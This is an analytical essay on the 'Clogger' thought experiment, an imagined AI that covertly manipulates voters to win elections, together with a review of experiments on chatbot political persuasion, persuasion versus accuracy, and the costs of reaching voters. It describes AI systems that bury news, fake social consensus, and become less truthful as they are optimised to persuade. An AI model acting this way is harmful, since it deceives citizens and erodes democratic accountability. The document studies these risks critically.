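# The Clogger Thought Experiment: Could an AI Campaign Machine Win Elections by Manipulating Voters?

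## The essay and its argument

Clogger is an imaginary AI system that runs an election campaign and whose only objective is for its client to win. Archon Fung, a political scientist, and Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar, both of Harvard University, invented it in June 2023 as a thought experiment about AI and democracy. Clogger sends messages individually to enormous numbers of voters and gets better at changing their votes, without hacking voting machines or forging ballots. Fung and Lessig argued that a candidate who won this way would not have won democratically, and that once one campaign bought such a machine, its rivals would have little choice but to buy one too.

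Fung and Lessig had both worked on related problems for years. Fung studies public participation and deliberation, and directs the Ash Center for Democratic Governance and Innovation at the Harvard Kennedy School. Lessig became known for work on internet and copyright law, then turned to the corruption of political institutions. Lessig (2021) had already argued in *The First Amendment Does Not Protect Replicants* that the US constitutional guarantee of free speech should not cover sufficiently sophisticated machine speech, which he calls "replicant" speech.

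A US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, prompted the Clogger essay. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri brought up a new paper, *Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion*, by Eric Chu, Jacob Andreas and colleagues. They had found that a language model adapted to the news a particular group consumes could predict how that group would answer survey questions. Hawley asked what would happen when campaigns, companies or foreign governments used such predictions to "fine tune strategies to elicit certain responses" from voters (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "one of my areas of greatest concern", citing the models' general ability to manipulate and persuade people one-on-one. He also expected people to adapt, much as they had learnt to distrust photographs after Photoshop.

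Fung and Lessig set out to describe what Altman might have had in mind. Their essay appeared on 2 June in The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers, and on 7 June Scientific American published a version they had modified. In the original, which Fortune reprinted as *Here’s what it might look like if A.I. is deployed to sway elections*, Fung and Lessig (2023) wrote that the president would have won by having "the more effective AI", and not because policies or ideas had persuaded more Americans. They cut that sentence from the Scientific American version, *How AI Could Take Over Elections*, but kept the conclusion that depends on it.

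### What Clogger would do

Clogger combines techniques that already existed in 2023, including large language models and microtargeting. A large language model is an AI system, trained on text, that can write messages and hold conversations. Microtargeting means using data about a person or small group to choose or write a political message for them. *The Impact of Technologies in Political Campaigns* (2019) describes how parties used software to link personal data with location data and find voters who might be open to persuasion, then sent activists to talk to them at their doors. Clogger would both select the voters and talk to them.

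Clogger would also produce far more messages than an advertiser, who makes a fairly small number of ads and decides who sees which. A language model can write new texts, emails and social media posts for each voter throughout a campaign, perhaps with images and video, and can tailor them to what that voter has browsed and posted.

The messages would improve through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries something, receives a score, and does more of whatever scored well. This is how programs learnt to play Go and chess better than any human. In a campaign, the system might send two messages about hospital waiting times to two groups of voters, see which group's opinion of the candidate improved more, write new variants of the better message, and repeat this thousands of times.

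Fung and Lessig's comparison of Clogger with a program that plays Go is too generous, because they pass over how hard it would be for Clogger to learn whether it had succeeded. A program that plays chess or Go finds out after every game whether it won. An election happens only once, and because ballots are secret, no campaign learns how a given person voted. Clogger would have to learn from substitutes such as polls, clicks and replies, or from a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict how well a message will work. Training on what people say will make it good at changing what they say, but that may not change how they vote, since some voters will agree with a chatbot just to end the conversation. This doesn't rule Clogger out, because human campaigns rely on the same substitutes.

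Finally, Clogger would hold conversations that develop over months. Its messages to a voter in October could draw on what that voter had told it in March and on anything it had learnt from millions of other exchanges in between.

Clogger's objective does not limit it to political messages, and the essay describes other tactics it might use. It might send a voter who leans towards the opponent and loves a sport so much sports news that the opponent's messages are buried. It might time off-putting advertisements, such as those for incontinence products, to arrive alongside the opponent's messages. Or it might interfere with a voter's social media groups to give the impression that family, neighbours and friends all support its client.

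Clogger's objective doesn't include accuracy either. Language models tend to invent facts, which is known as hallucination. This is a serious defect in a tool for doctors, but for Clogger it matters only if a false statement loses votes. Fung and Lessig also write that the machine has "no way of knowing what is true or false". Their argument doesn't need this claim, because a machine that could tell true from false would still send whichever message won more votes. The claim is also doubtful for current models that can look things up.

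The essay also describes Clogger as a black box, so people could not know what strategies it uses. A voter can read the message on the screen but can't see why the machine chose it or what the neighbours received instead.

### The steps of the argument

Suppose, the essay continues, that the Republican presidential campaign had deployed Clogger in 2024. The Democrats would probably have answered with a similar machine, which Fung and Lessig call Dogger. The winner would be the client of the more effective machine, and the content that won would have come from a system with no political ideas of its own. Their word for the resulting form of government is Clogocracy. Set out as premises and a conclusion, the reasoning runs like this:

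1. Somebody can build a machine that writes to each voter individually, learns from the results and aims only at victory.
2. Such a machine would change enough votes to decide an election.
3. Once one campaign uses it, competition forces the others to follow.
4. The winner then owes the office to having the better machine, and not to policies or ideas.
5. So the election is not democratic, even though the speeches, the voting and the counting all took place as usual.

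The essay contains no estimate of how many votes Clogger would change. Its only figure is in a mock disclaimer, where a voter would read that a message should raise the chance of a vote for "Sam Jones" by 0.0002%. If that means percentage points, it is two votes per million messages. One message to each of 100 million voters would produce 200 votes. A thousand messages to each would produce 200,000 if the effects added up, which is unlikely because people tire of messages. Tiny effects could still matter in a close election. In 2020 Joe Biden's combined margin in Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin was about 43,000 votes, and without those states he would not have had a majority in the electoral college.

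The claim about competition is the strongest of the five. If a machine gains a campaign two points when its rival has none, and two machines cancel out, each campaign does better by using one, whatever the other does. Fung and Lessig add that political consultants might see using it as a professional duty to their clients. The pressure to use it depends on what campaign managers believe, since they will buy a machine they think works even if it doesn't. Clogger could therefore spread through politics, wasting money and annoying people, without changing many votes or bringing about Clogocracy.

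The essay describes two paths for the elected president. The president could carry out the party's programme, although it may have had little to do with why people voted as they did. Or the president could keep following the machine, adopting whatever messages and policies it predicts will bring re-election. In that case, the president would have no agenda beyond keeping power.

### When the machines cancel out

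If Clogger and Dogger are about equally good, it is hard to see how either of them won the election. If Clogger's client would have led by *m* without any machines, and Clogger adds *c* to that lead while Dogger takes away *d*, the final lead is *m* + *c* − *d*. When *c* equals *d*, the result is the same as it would have been without the machines. A candidate can even win with the worse machine. For example, a natural lead of three points, plus four from Clogger and minus five from Dogger, leaves a lead of two. The essay's statement that the client of the more effective machine wins is therefore true only when the gap between the machines is larger than the lead they have to overturn. The gap may be large enough in a close election, but it won't be in a landslide.

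Fung and Lessig have a decent reply, because their argument contains two complaints, one about who wins and the other about why people vote as they do. Suppose Clogger moves five million people one way and Dogger moves five million the other way. The totals don't change, but ten million people have now voted as they did because a machine manipulated them, and the president can no longer treat the result as a mandate for any policy. If both machines crowd out political news with sport, voters know less about the candidates even if neither machine gains an advantage. Cancellation does, however, defeat the claim that "a machine would have won the election rather than a person".

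### Manipulation and honest persuasion

The complaint about voters' reasons assumes that the machines manipulate people. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, in which one person covertly steers another's decision, usually by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. Someone who persuades gives reasons openly, so the listener can weigh them. The essay's examples are manipulative by this definition. The sports fan doesn't know that anything is being buried, and the voter whose friends all seem to back Sam Jones is seeing a false picture of their support. At the Senate hearing, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised the same worry that language models may shift people's views without their noticing.

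Clogger would send whatever message was most likely to win a vote, whether or not it was deceptive. If an accurate answer to an undecided voter's question about hospital funding would work best, Clogger would send that. The voter might know that a machine wrote it, check the figures, and change sides for a good reason. It would be strange to call this vote unfree. So when Fung and Lessig write that the AI would have manipulated voters, they are predicting which messages win votes, and the essay gives no evidence for that prediction.

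A machine that persuaded honestly could still do some of the same harm. Accurate statements can mislead by selection. If a campaign tells pensioners only about the pension rise and parents only about the school budget, neither group learns that the candidate can't pay for both. Human politicians have always done this, though they risk one audience hearing what they told the other. Thomas Christiano's *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy* (2022) raises a further problem, about equality. It starts from the fact that most citizens have little time, money or energy to spend on politics. Those whose circumstances leave them less politically sophisticated are easier to manipulate with algorithmic messages, and this deepens political inequality. Christiano is writing about manipulation, but part of the worry applies to honest messages too. If only one side can afford a machine that talks to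 every voter individually, the result will tilt towards that side even if the machine never lies. But that is an old problem with money in politics, and a much weaker charge than the one in the essay.

The best answer open to Fung and Lessig is that Clogger would be honest only by accident. It gave the voter an accurate answer about hospitals because that answer tested well, and it would have given a frightening falsehood if that had tested better. People can reasonably want more from an election than for good arguments to prevail only while they happen to be the most effective way to win votes.

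### What consultants already do

That answer would also condemn many human campaigns. Consultants test slogans on focus groups, send whichever version of an email raises more money and, like Clogger, sometimes disregard policy. The security technologist Bruce Schneier made roughly this objection to Fung in the summer of 2026, as a guest on *Terms of Engagement*, an Ash Center podcast that Fung co-hosts. Schneier agreed that people would use AI to manipulate voters, but said that "manipulation is older than AI" and blamed companies whose business models depend on manipulation. The legal scholar Nathaniel Persily argues similarly in *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* (2026) that AI helps good and bad actors alike pursue the goals they always had. Persily also points out that a challenger with little money could use AI to compete against a well-funded incumbent, a benefit that the Clogger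 story leaves out.

Schneier (2024) also supplied a reply in *How AI Will Change Democracy*, arguing that when AI takes over a human task it can change the task's speed, scale, scope and sophistication, and that enough change in degree can become a change in kind. High-speed share trading is still buying and selling, but it works quite differently from trading by people. Clogger would be similar in some respects, since no campaign could employ enough people to hold a months-long private conversation with every voter in the country.

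The most important difference, though, is probably who knows what the campaign is saying. In a human campaign, somebody writes the dirty leaflet, and that person can refuse, resign or talk to a reporter. Opponents can see a television advertisement and answer it. With Clogger, the candidate and the opponents may not know what messages it has sent privately to millions of people. This loss of accountability would remain even if Clogger were no more persuasive than a good consultant. It still wouldn't mean that a machine had won the election, because people chose to buy Clogger and switched it on, and a person takes office.

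### How much democracy requires

The conclusion also depends on what an election is for. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), Joseph Schumpeter defined democracy as a competition between leaders for the people's vote, and thought that politicians largely manufacture the popular will they claim to obey. By that standard, Clogger against Dogger is an ordinary democratic contest that uses new technology. Fung and Lessig need a more demanding standard, which requires votes to express judgements that voters formed for themselves.

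Some of the essay's first readers doubted that elections had ever met such a standard. Equality by Lot, a blog about choosing public bodies by lottery, responded with a post, *Fung and Lessig*, that proposed citizens' assemblies as the solution. One commenter argued that voters in mass elections can't deliberate anyway, and that "whoever sets the menu of options controls policy", however well informed the voters are. Another asked why citizens drawn by lot should resist individual manipulation any better than voters do. The answer was that they would look at the same evidence and discuss it face to face. This suggests that much of the harm in Clogger comes from isolation, since each voter receives private messages that nobody else can check or contradict.

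Even someone who accepts Schumpeter's definition should worry about the president who keeps following the machine. Competition for votes is valuable largely because voters can throw out a bad government, and a president who can manipulate voters into approving has less need to govern well. Yet even for a president who wants only re-election, the surest route might be low prices and working hospitals, in which case the machine would recommend those. Fung and Lessig assume that manipulation would be easier, which is more plausible for matters voters can't observe directly, such as foreign policy, than for the price of food.

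### Disempowerment without superintelligence

Many warnings about AI concern artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed people at nearly every kind of mental work. Fung and Lessig end the essay with the wider claim that humanity could collectively lose power without it, because "overeager campaigners and consultants" with sufficiently effective tools might be enough. This is in tension with the idea of a machine winning the election, since it puts people back in charge of the tools, but it is more defensible. Voters can lose their say to other people who use machines, and the machines' general ability matters less than how well they influence votes.

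Lessig has continued with this theme. In a TED talk, *How AI could hack democracy*, Lessig (2025) warned that AI had already passed a point that deserves more attention, well before reaching superintelligence. In a February 2026 interview, *How to Knock Out Super PACs with Lawrence Lessig*, Lessig criticized AI built to hold people's attention, which can damage democracy with no campaign behind it. Lessig now prefers to protect democracy through the kind of deliberation that citizens' assemblies offer, an approach set out in *Protected Democracy* (Lessig, 2025).

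Fung's later work is less fatalistic than the 2023 essay, in which he and Lessig called the use of AI campaign machines "almost irresistible". *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (Flanigan, Foos and colleagues, 2026), a chapter Fung co-wrote, reports that AI has shown persuasive abilities beyond those of traditional campaign methods, and warns that control could end up with platforms and well-resourced actors. But it holds that the effect on democracy depends on competition, regulation, political leadership and how organisations adopt the technology, as well as on its capabilities. On the podcast with Schneier, Fung said that the biggest democratic decision about AI may be what kind of AI to build, and that the American public currently has no real say in it.

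## Experiments on whether AI changes political views and actions

When Fung and Lessig invented Clogger in 2023, they had no measurements of how much an AI could sway a voter. Researchers have since run randomised experiments on several of the abilities they imagined for it. In most of these, people state an opinion, talk to an AI or read something it has written, and then state their opinion again. A comparison group has a neutral conversation, no conversation, or one that argues the opposite case. The persuasion effect is the average difference between the groups. Many of the trials measure opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. A two-point rise on that scale may mean that everyone has become slightly warmer towards a candidate without anyone changing sides, so it doesn't translate directly into two more votes per hundred people.

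### Conversation

The trials that most resemble a campaign come from *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025). Before the 2024 presidential election, the researchers asked 2,306 Americans to place themselves on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump), then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for one of the two. The chatbot received what the person had written about the policy or personal quality that mattered most to them. After three rounds of messages, people who had talked to the pro-Trump chatbot were 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who had talked to the pro-Harris one. Voters moved most when the chatbot argued for the candidate they opposed. Harris voters moved almost four points towards Trump, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris, according to Science News' *Chatbots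 spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,530 people in Canada and 2,118 in Poland before the 2025 elections there. Each chatbot moved people about five points from where they started, in opposite directions, which left a gap of about ten points between the two groups. The largest effect came from a smaller trial on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without strong views on the measure, the chatbots arguing for and against it produced a 23-point gap. Clogger would probably be most effective where voters know little about the choice, as in referendums and local elections, and least effective in the presidential race that the essay describes.

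The chatbots also changed how people said they would vote. The share of Americans who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a talk with the pro-Harris chatbot, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised his share by 1.4 points. In Canada, the gains were 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the US effect on candidate preference remained a month later. But in the published reviews of the manuscript, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Rand, 2025), one of the journal's referees argued that a committed partisan who slips from 100 to 98 has conceded very little.

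It is unclear whether the participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. The journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), says they did. But according to the supplementary material of Lin and colleagues, the researchers told the American participants that the AI was neutral and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. If participants believed this, the US trial measured something close to the hidden influence that Fung and Lessig feared, and it is a poor guide to how people respond to a chatbot that discloses which side it is on.

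None of these trials shows whether conversation works better than a leaflet. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly, using 76,977 responses from adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes. Some people instead read a 200-word message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o or the larger GPT-4.5. Talking to GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 points (41%) more than reading its message. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points (52%). A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

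Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that conversation with an AI was no more persuasive than a single general message. In May 2024 they ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another on politics in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 sent some people the general message and held six-turn conversations with others. Opinions generally moved by 2.5 to 4 points. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of two points, so they should have picked up an advantage for conversation like the one in the British trials.

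A likely explanation is the amount of information. In the American experiments, the AI made much the same core arguments in every format, so conversation added interaction but little substance. In the British trials, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI was most persuasive when it filled the conversation with facts, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Conversation may work mainly because it leaves room for more claims. None of these experiments tested the months of conversation that the essay imagines, during which a voter might come to trust the AI or tire of it.

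### Personalisation

Tailoring messages to each voter has turned out to matter much less than the essay assumed. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 up to nine facts about a person, such as age and political affiliation, and had it write a message for that person on one of four issues. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 points and the untailored ones by 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. On two of the issues, sanctions against China and support for NATO, tailoring made the messages clearly less persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have represented each group's views crudely, which made its tailored messages seem stereotyped.

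The much larger British trials did find a small benefit from personalising. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods, from giving the AI a person's stated views to training it on personal data. The average gain was 0.43 points, and no method gained more than one point. In Poland, Lin and colleagues tested a version of their chatbot that did not personalise its arguments. The gap between the two sides shrank by 1.6 points, but this estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

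Clogger would have more information about voters than these systems had. Over months of conversation, it could also learn which approaches had failed on a particular person, a possibility none of these trials tested. Even without personal data, a chatbot adapts to people by responding to what they say. Microtargeting also includes choosing whom to approach, which could matter more than rewriting the message, since opponents moved much more than supporters in the US trial. Still, a Clogger with no personal data would have lost little of its persuasive power in these experiments.

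### Learning from feedback

Clogger is supposed to improve by trial and error, and Hackenburg and colleagues built a modest version of such a system. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations in which they had measured how much the person's opinion changed. In new conversations, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. The chatbot itself didn't change, so all the improvement came from choosing better among its drafts.

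This method added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of open models, which anyone can download and modify. The effect of a small version of Meta's Llama rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The most advanced commercial models gained only 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too alike for the choice to matter much. OpenAI's own training added more, making the March 2025 version of GPT-4o 3.5 points more persuasive than the August version. A campaign might therefore gain more by waiting for the next model than by training its own.

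The researchers could train a reward model because they asked people for their opinions before and after. Clogger wants votes, and ballots are secret. But even a campaign that could see every ballot would struggle to learn from small effects. A rough calculation, which comes from none of these studies, shows why. Suppose the race is close and the campaign sends one message to one group of voters and a different message to another. By the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5% risk of a false alarm), the number of voters it needs in each group is about

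*n* = 4 / *d*²

where *d* is the difference in vote share, written as a fraction. The 4 comes from how noisy votes are. In a close race each vote has a variance of about ¼, so the difference between two groups of *n* voters has a standard error of √(1/(2*n*)), and *d* has to be about 2.8 times as large as that.

For a difference of one percentage point, *d* is 0.01 and each group needs 40,000 voters. A national campaign could run a test that size, but not for thousands of messages at once. For the 0.0002 points in the essay's mock disclaimer, *d* is 0.000002 and each group needs a trillion voters, more than a hundred times the world's population, so comparing votes could never show whether such a message worked.

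A model that generalises across voters partly avoids this problem because it doesn't have to test each message separately. The conversations used to train the reward model covered all 707 issues, with about 80 conversations per issue, far too few to compare two messages on any one of them. The model could still learn what successful replies had in common. If evidence persuades people about housing and railways, it will probably persuade them about hospitals too. But such a model mostly learns what works on people in general.

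A campaign could even train its machine on simulated voters. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small open models, Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Each model wrote pairs of campaign statements based on candidates' biographies. Another language model played twenty voters with different personalities, who chose the statement they preferred, and El and Zou trained the models on the winners. In a second version, the models also learnt to predict the voters' reasons. The trained models then beat the untrained ones in 52% to 55% of contests before simulated voters, but nobody knows whether real voters would agree with the simulated ones. El and Zou tested only sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained Llama's version 56% of the time.

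### Persuasion and accuracy

The models that learnt to win simulated votes also became less truthful, although they were instructed to stick to the facts. The share of Qwen's statements that GPT-4o judged to contain disinformation rose from 5.7% to about 7%, and Llama's rose from 5.1% to 6.4%. Populist rhetoric also increased. El and Zou's abstract reports a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 22.3% more disinformation, but the first figure is for Llama and the second is for Qwen. In both models the increase in disinformation was fairly mild, at about a quarter, and disinformation remained uncommon.

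Hackenburg and colleagues found a larger trade-off between persuasion and accuracy in conversations with real people. Across all conversations, 81% of the AI's claims were accurate. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence made it more persuasive, but 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Using the reward model to choose replies also lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move opinion by 15.9 points on average. Conversations of that kind contained about 22 checkable claims, 30% of which were inaccurate.

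Lies do not seem to persuade better than the truth. When researchers told the largest Llama model to make things up, it became no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the trials, false claims also had no extra persuasive effect after accounting for the total number of claims. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain stressed that neither of the two big studies claims that inaccurate information is more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both, told Science News that a chatbot that has to keep supplying more facts will "run out of good ones" and use worse ones.

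These results count against Fung and Lessig's prediction that Clogger would win by manipulation. Facts persuaded people more than psychological techniques did. One such technique, moral reframing, recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and it worked less well than telling the AI to be persuasive. When Lin and colleagues barred their chatbots from using facts and evidence, the gap between the two sides fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada, and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. People apparently want reasons, but nobody can check 22 claims in a nine-minute conversation, so a chatbot can look as if it is reasoning openly while a third of what it says is wrong. In all three countries, the chatbots that supported the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims, even though they were instructed to be factual.

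### From opinions to actions

Opinions help a campaign only when people act on them. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in the UK with 14,779 people and more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The AI tried to persuade people to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, while a control group talked to an AI about a non-political topic. People counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

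The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These are large effects for about seven minutes of conversation. People also gave more to the organisations, but only about eight pence each.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few data points, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The fact-heavy strategy is stronger evidence of a difference. It was among the best of the eight at changing opinions but the worst at producing signatures, which it increased by 16.2 points. An AI that could mix all the strategies, including emotional appeals and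 getting people to plan exactly when they would act, increased signatures by 23.7 points.

This result illustrates Clogger's feedback problem. A machine that scored itself by changes in opinion would end up piling on facts, which was the weakest way to get people to act. The result also makes the finding about facts and psychological techniques less reassuring, because that finding comes from trials that measured opinions.

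The two kinds of effect also appeared in different people. Opinions changed mostly among those who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already agreed with it. Lin and colleagues found something similar in the United States, where Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot rated their likelihood of voting 2.1 points higher than those who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot. The pro-Trump chatbot likewise raised Trump supporters' ratings. Clogger might therefore win more votes by getting its client's supporters to the polls than by converting opponents. It would also get better feedback on turnout than on persuasion, since public records in the United States show who voted but not for whom. But a candidate who wins through higher turnout among supporters can still claim that those voters wanted the policies on offer, so such a win would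 fall far short of Clogocracy.

None of these trials measured actual votes. Lin and colleagues asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day, and a referee criticised the US study for not measuring real behaviour such as turnout. Signing a petition is real behaviour, but it takes little effort, and participants were asked to sign right after the conversation. A vote may come weeks later, after people have heard from the other side. The participants were also taking part in paid surveys, so the trials measure only what happens once someone is already talking to the AI. Measuring the effect on votes would require randomly assigning whole precincts to an AI campaign and comparing the counts.

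## Reaching voters: costs, ordinary campaigning and the 2026 midterms

The researchers behind those experiments paid people for their attention. Campaigns can't do that for a whole electorate, and this is the strongest reason to doubt that Clogger would work. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. The experiments measure only acceptance. Clogger would also have to get voters to open its messages, read them and write back.

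### Why reach matters so much

Campaigns have trouble changing votes even when they reach voters. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman gathered 40 field experiments on campaign contact, such as canvassing, phone calls and mail, and ran nine more. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), they estimated that contact had, on average, about zero effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections. Contact worked better in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels to choose. This fits the chatbot trials, in which the effect was far larger for a Massachusetts ballot measure than for the presidential race.

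An average effect of about zero means that nobody should expect an effect of several points in a survey to reappear in a real campaign. Contact might still decide some elections through an effect too small for field experiments to detect. By the formula in the previous section, detecting an effect of a tenth of a point takes four million voters in each group, far more than these experiments can survey.

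Ben Tappin, who worked on the British chatbot trials, thinks research has concentrated on how persuasive messages are when their reach matters more. His *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) treats the total effect of a message as the number of people who see it multiplied by its effect on each of them. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the best messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. For example, a chatbot that won over 5 in every 100 people and talked to 100,000 would gain 5,000 votes. An advertisement that won over only one person in 1,000 but reached 20 million would gain 20,000.

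This argument does not rule out Clogger, because a machine could learn to get attention much more easily than to win votes. A campaign can see within minutes who replies to a text. By the same statistical standards as before, it would need about 7,700 texts of each version to detect a rise in the reply rate from 1% to 1.5%. A million texts would be enough to compare more than a hundred opening lines. But the line that gets the most replies might mostly attract people who want to argue.

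### AI against advertisements and expert persuaders

The value of using AI to reach voters depends on how much better it works than what campaigns already use. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found no clear advantage. In their first experiment, with 5,198 Americans, some people talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet about letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge residents, while others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained a month later. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it identified itself as a human or an AI. In a second experiment, with 5,267 people and three issues, real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds were about as persuasive as the newer Claude 3.7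 Sonnet.

Later models have been more persuasive than the advertisements they were tested against. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two more experiments with 19,145 participants. In the first, run in August 2025, four chatbots raised support on the immigration question by an average of 20.3 points, against 13.5 for an advertisement. On the minimum wage the figures were 13.6 and 5.9, but this comparison is weaker because a technical fault had left the advertisement blank. The researchers instead used its effect from the 2025 study, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. They took all these measurements straight after the chat, so nobody knows whether the new models' advantage lasts.

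The newer chatbots also wrote much more, typically 614 words per conversation, compared with fewer than 300 in the 2025 experiments. That may explain part of their gain, since the British trials linked making more claims to greater persuasion. But in the follow-up, telling GPT-4.1 to concentrate on information cut its effect from 17.1 points to 12.7, and the same instruction raised the other three models' effects by less than two points each.

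Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against expert persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 points more than they did. It also beat 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points. When the task was to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

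The AI won by writing more. It produced 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it only tied with debaters they had coached using the AI's methods. Few people will read a 300-word text message from a campaign, and an AI that writes short texts loses most of its advantage over a skilled human, although no campaign can hire thousands of champion debaters.

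The effects also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people whose opinions they had measured. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to a level indistinguishable from zero. A campaign that talked to voters in the spring would have to keep talking to them until November. The researchers concede that even one conversation like theirs, typically 14 minutes long, is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

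### The cost of a vote

Chen and colleagues made the most careful attempt to put a price on this problem. In 2025 they bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, which is $3.63 each, and running the model added about five cents. If each conversation has the 5-point effect that remained after a month in their first experiment, it takes 20 conversations to gain a vote:

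$3.68 / 0.05 ≈ $74 per vote

Offering people a dollar to chat lowered the cost to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a company that supplies paid survey participants, lowered it to $48.

For comparison, they priced video advertisements that YouTube viewers can't skip. At $50 per thousand viewings, each viewing costs five cents. But people watching at home pay less attention than people in a survey, so the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the survey effect would survive. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used the lowest. One per cent of 5 points is 0.05 points, so

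$0.05 / 0.0005 = $100 per vote

Chen and colleagues assumed that chatbots would keep 100% of their survey effect. They state both assumptions, and both make chatbots look better, which is a reasonable way to avoid underestimating a threat. But the conclusion that chatbots may be cheaper depends entirely on treating the two methods differently. If an advertisement keeps a share *k* of its survey effect, a vote costs $1/*k*. At the experts' median of 14%, that is about $7, a tenth of the chatbot's price. Advertisements are cheaper if they keep more than about 1.4% of their effect. If chatbots also kept only 14%, a vote gained through one would cost more than $500.

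Better models make little difference. If the 20-point effect of the newer chatbots faded at the same rate as the older 13-point effect, about 8 points would remain, and a vote would cost $47. It is also generous to count these as votes, because the 5 points measure support for a policy on college fees. Lin and colleagues measured gains in voting intention in the United States of 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump. At those rates, a vote would cost $175 for Harris or $263 for Trump, before any fading.

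A rich campaign might pay these prices, but it would run out of willing voters. Of the 8,253 people who saw the invitation with the dollar attached, 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the invitation to 130 million adults, roughly half the adults in the country, would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Even these estimates may be too high, because people respond better to a university than to most other senders. At the same rate, showing it to all of the roughly 18 million adults in Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin would produce about 8,000 votes, less than a fifth of Biden's combined margin there in 2020.

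These limits apply to conversations, but Clogger would also send posts, images and advertisements, which people see without agreeing to a conversation. Chen and colleagues accept that flooding social media might be more cost-effective than chatting. But AI-written posts compete for attention with every other post, and the evidence that AI beats ordinary campaigning comes from long conversations full of claims, which few voters will agree to have.

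### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns in the 2026 midterms tried a cheaper way to start conversations by texting people. Javaid (2026) reports in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that a person almost always writes and sends the first text, and an AI takes over when somebody replies. One vendor, Convos, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026. By July it had reached about half that target.

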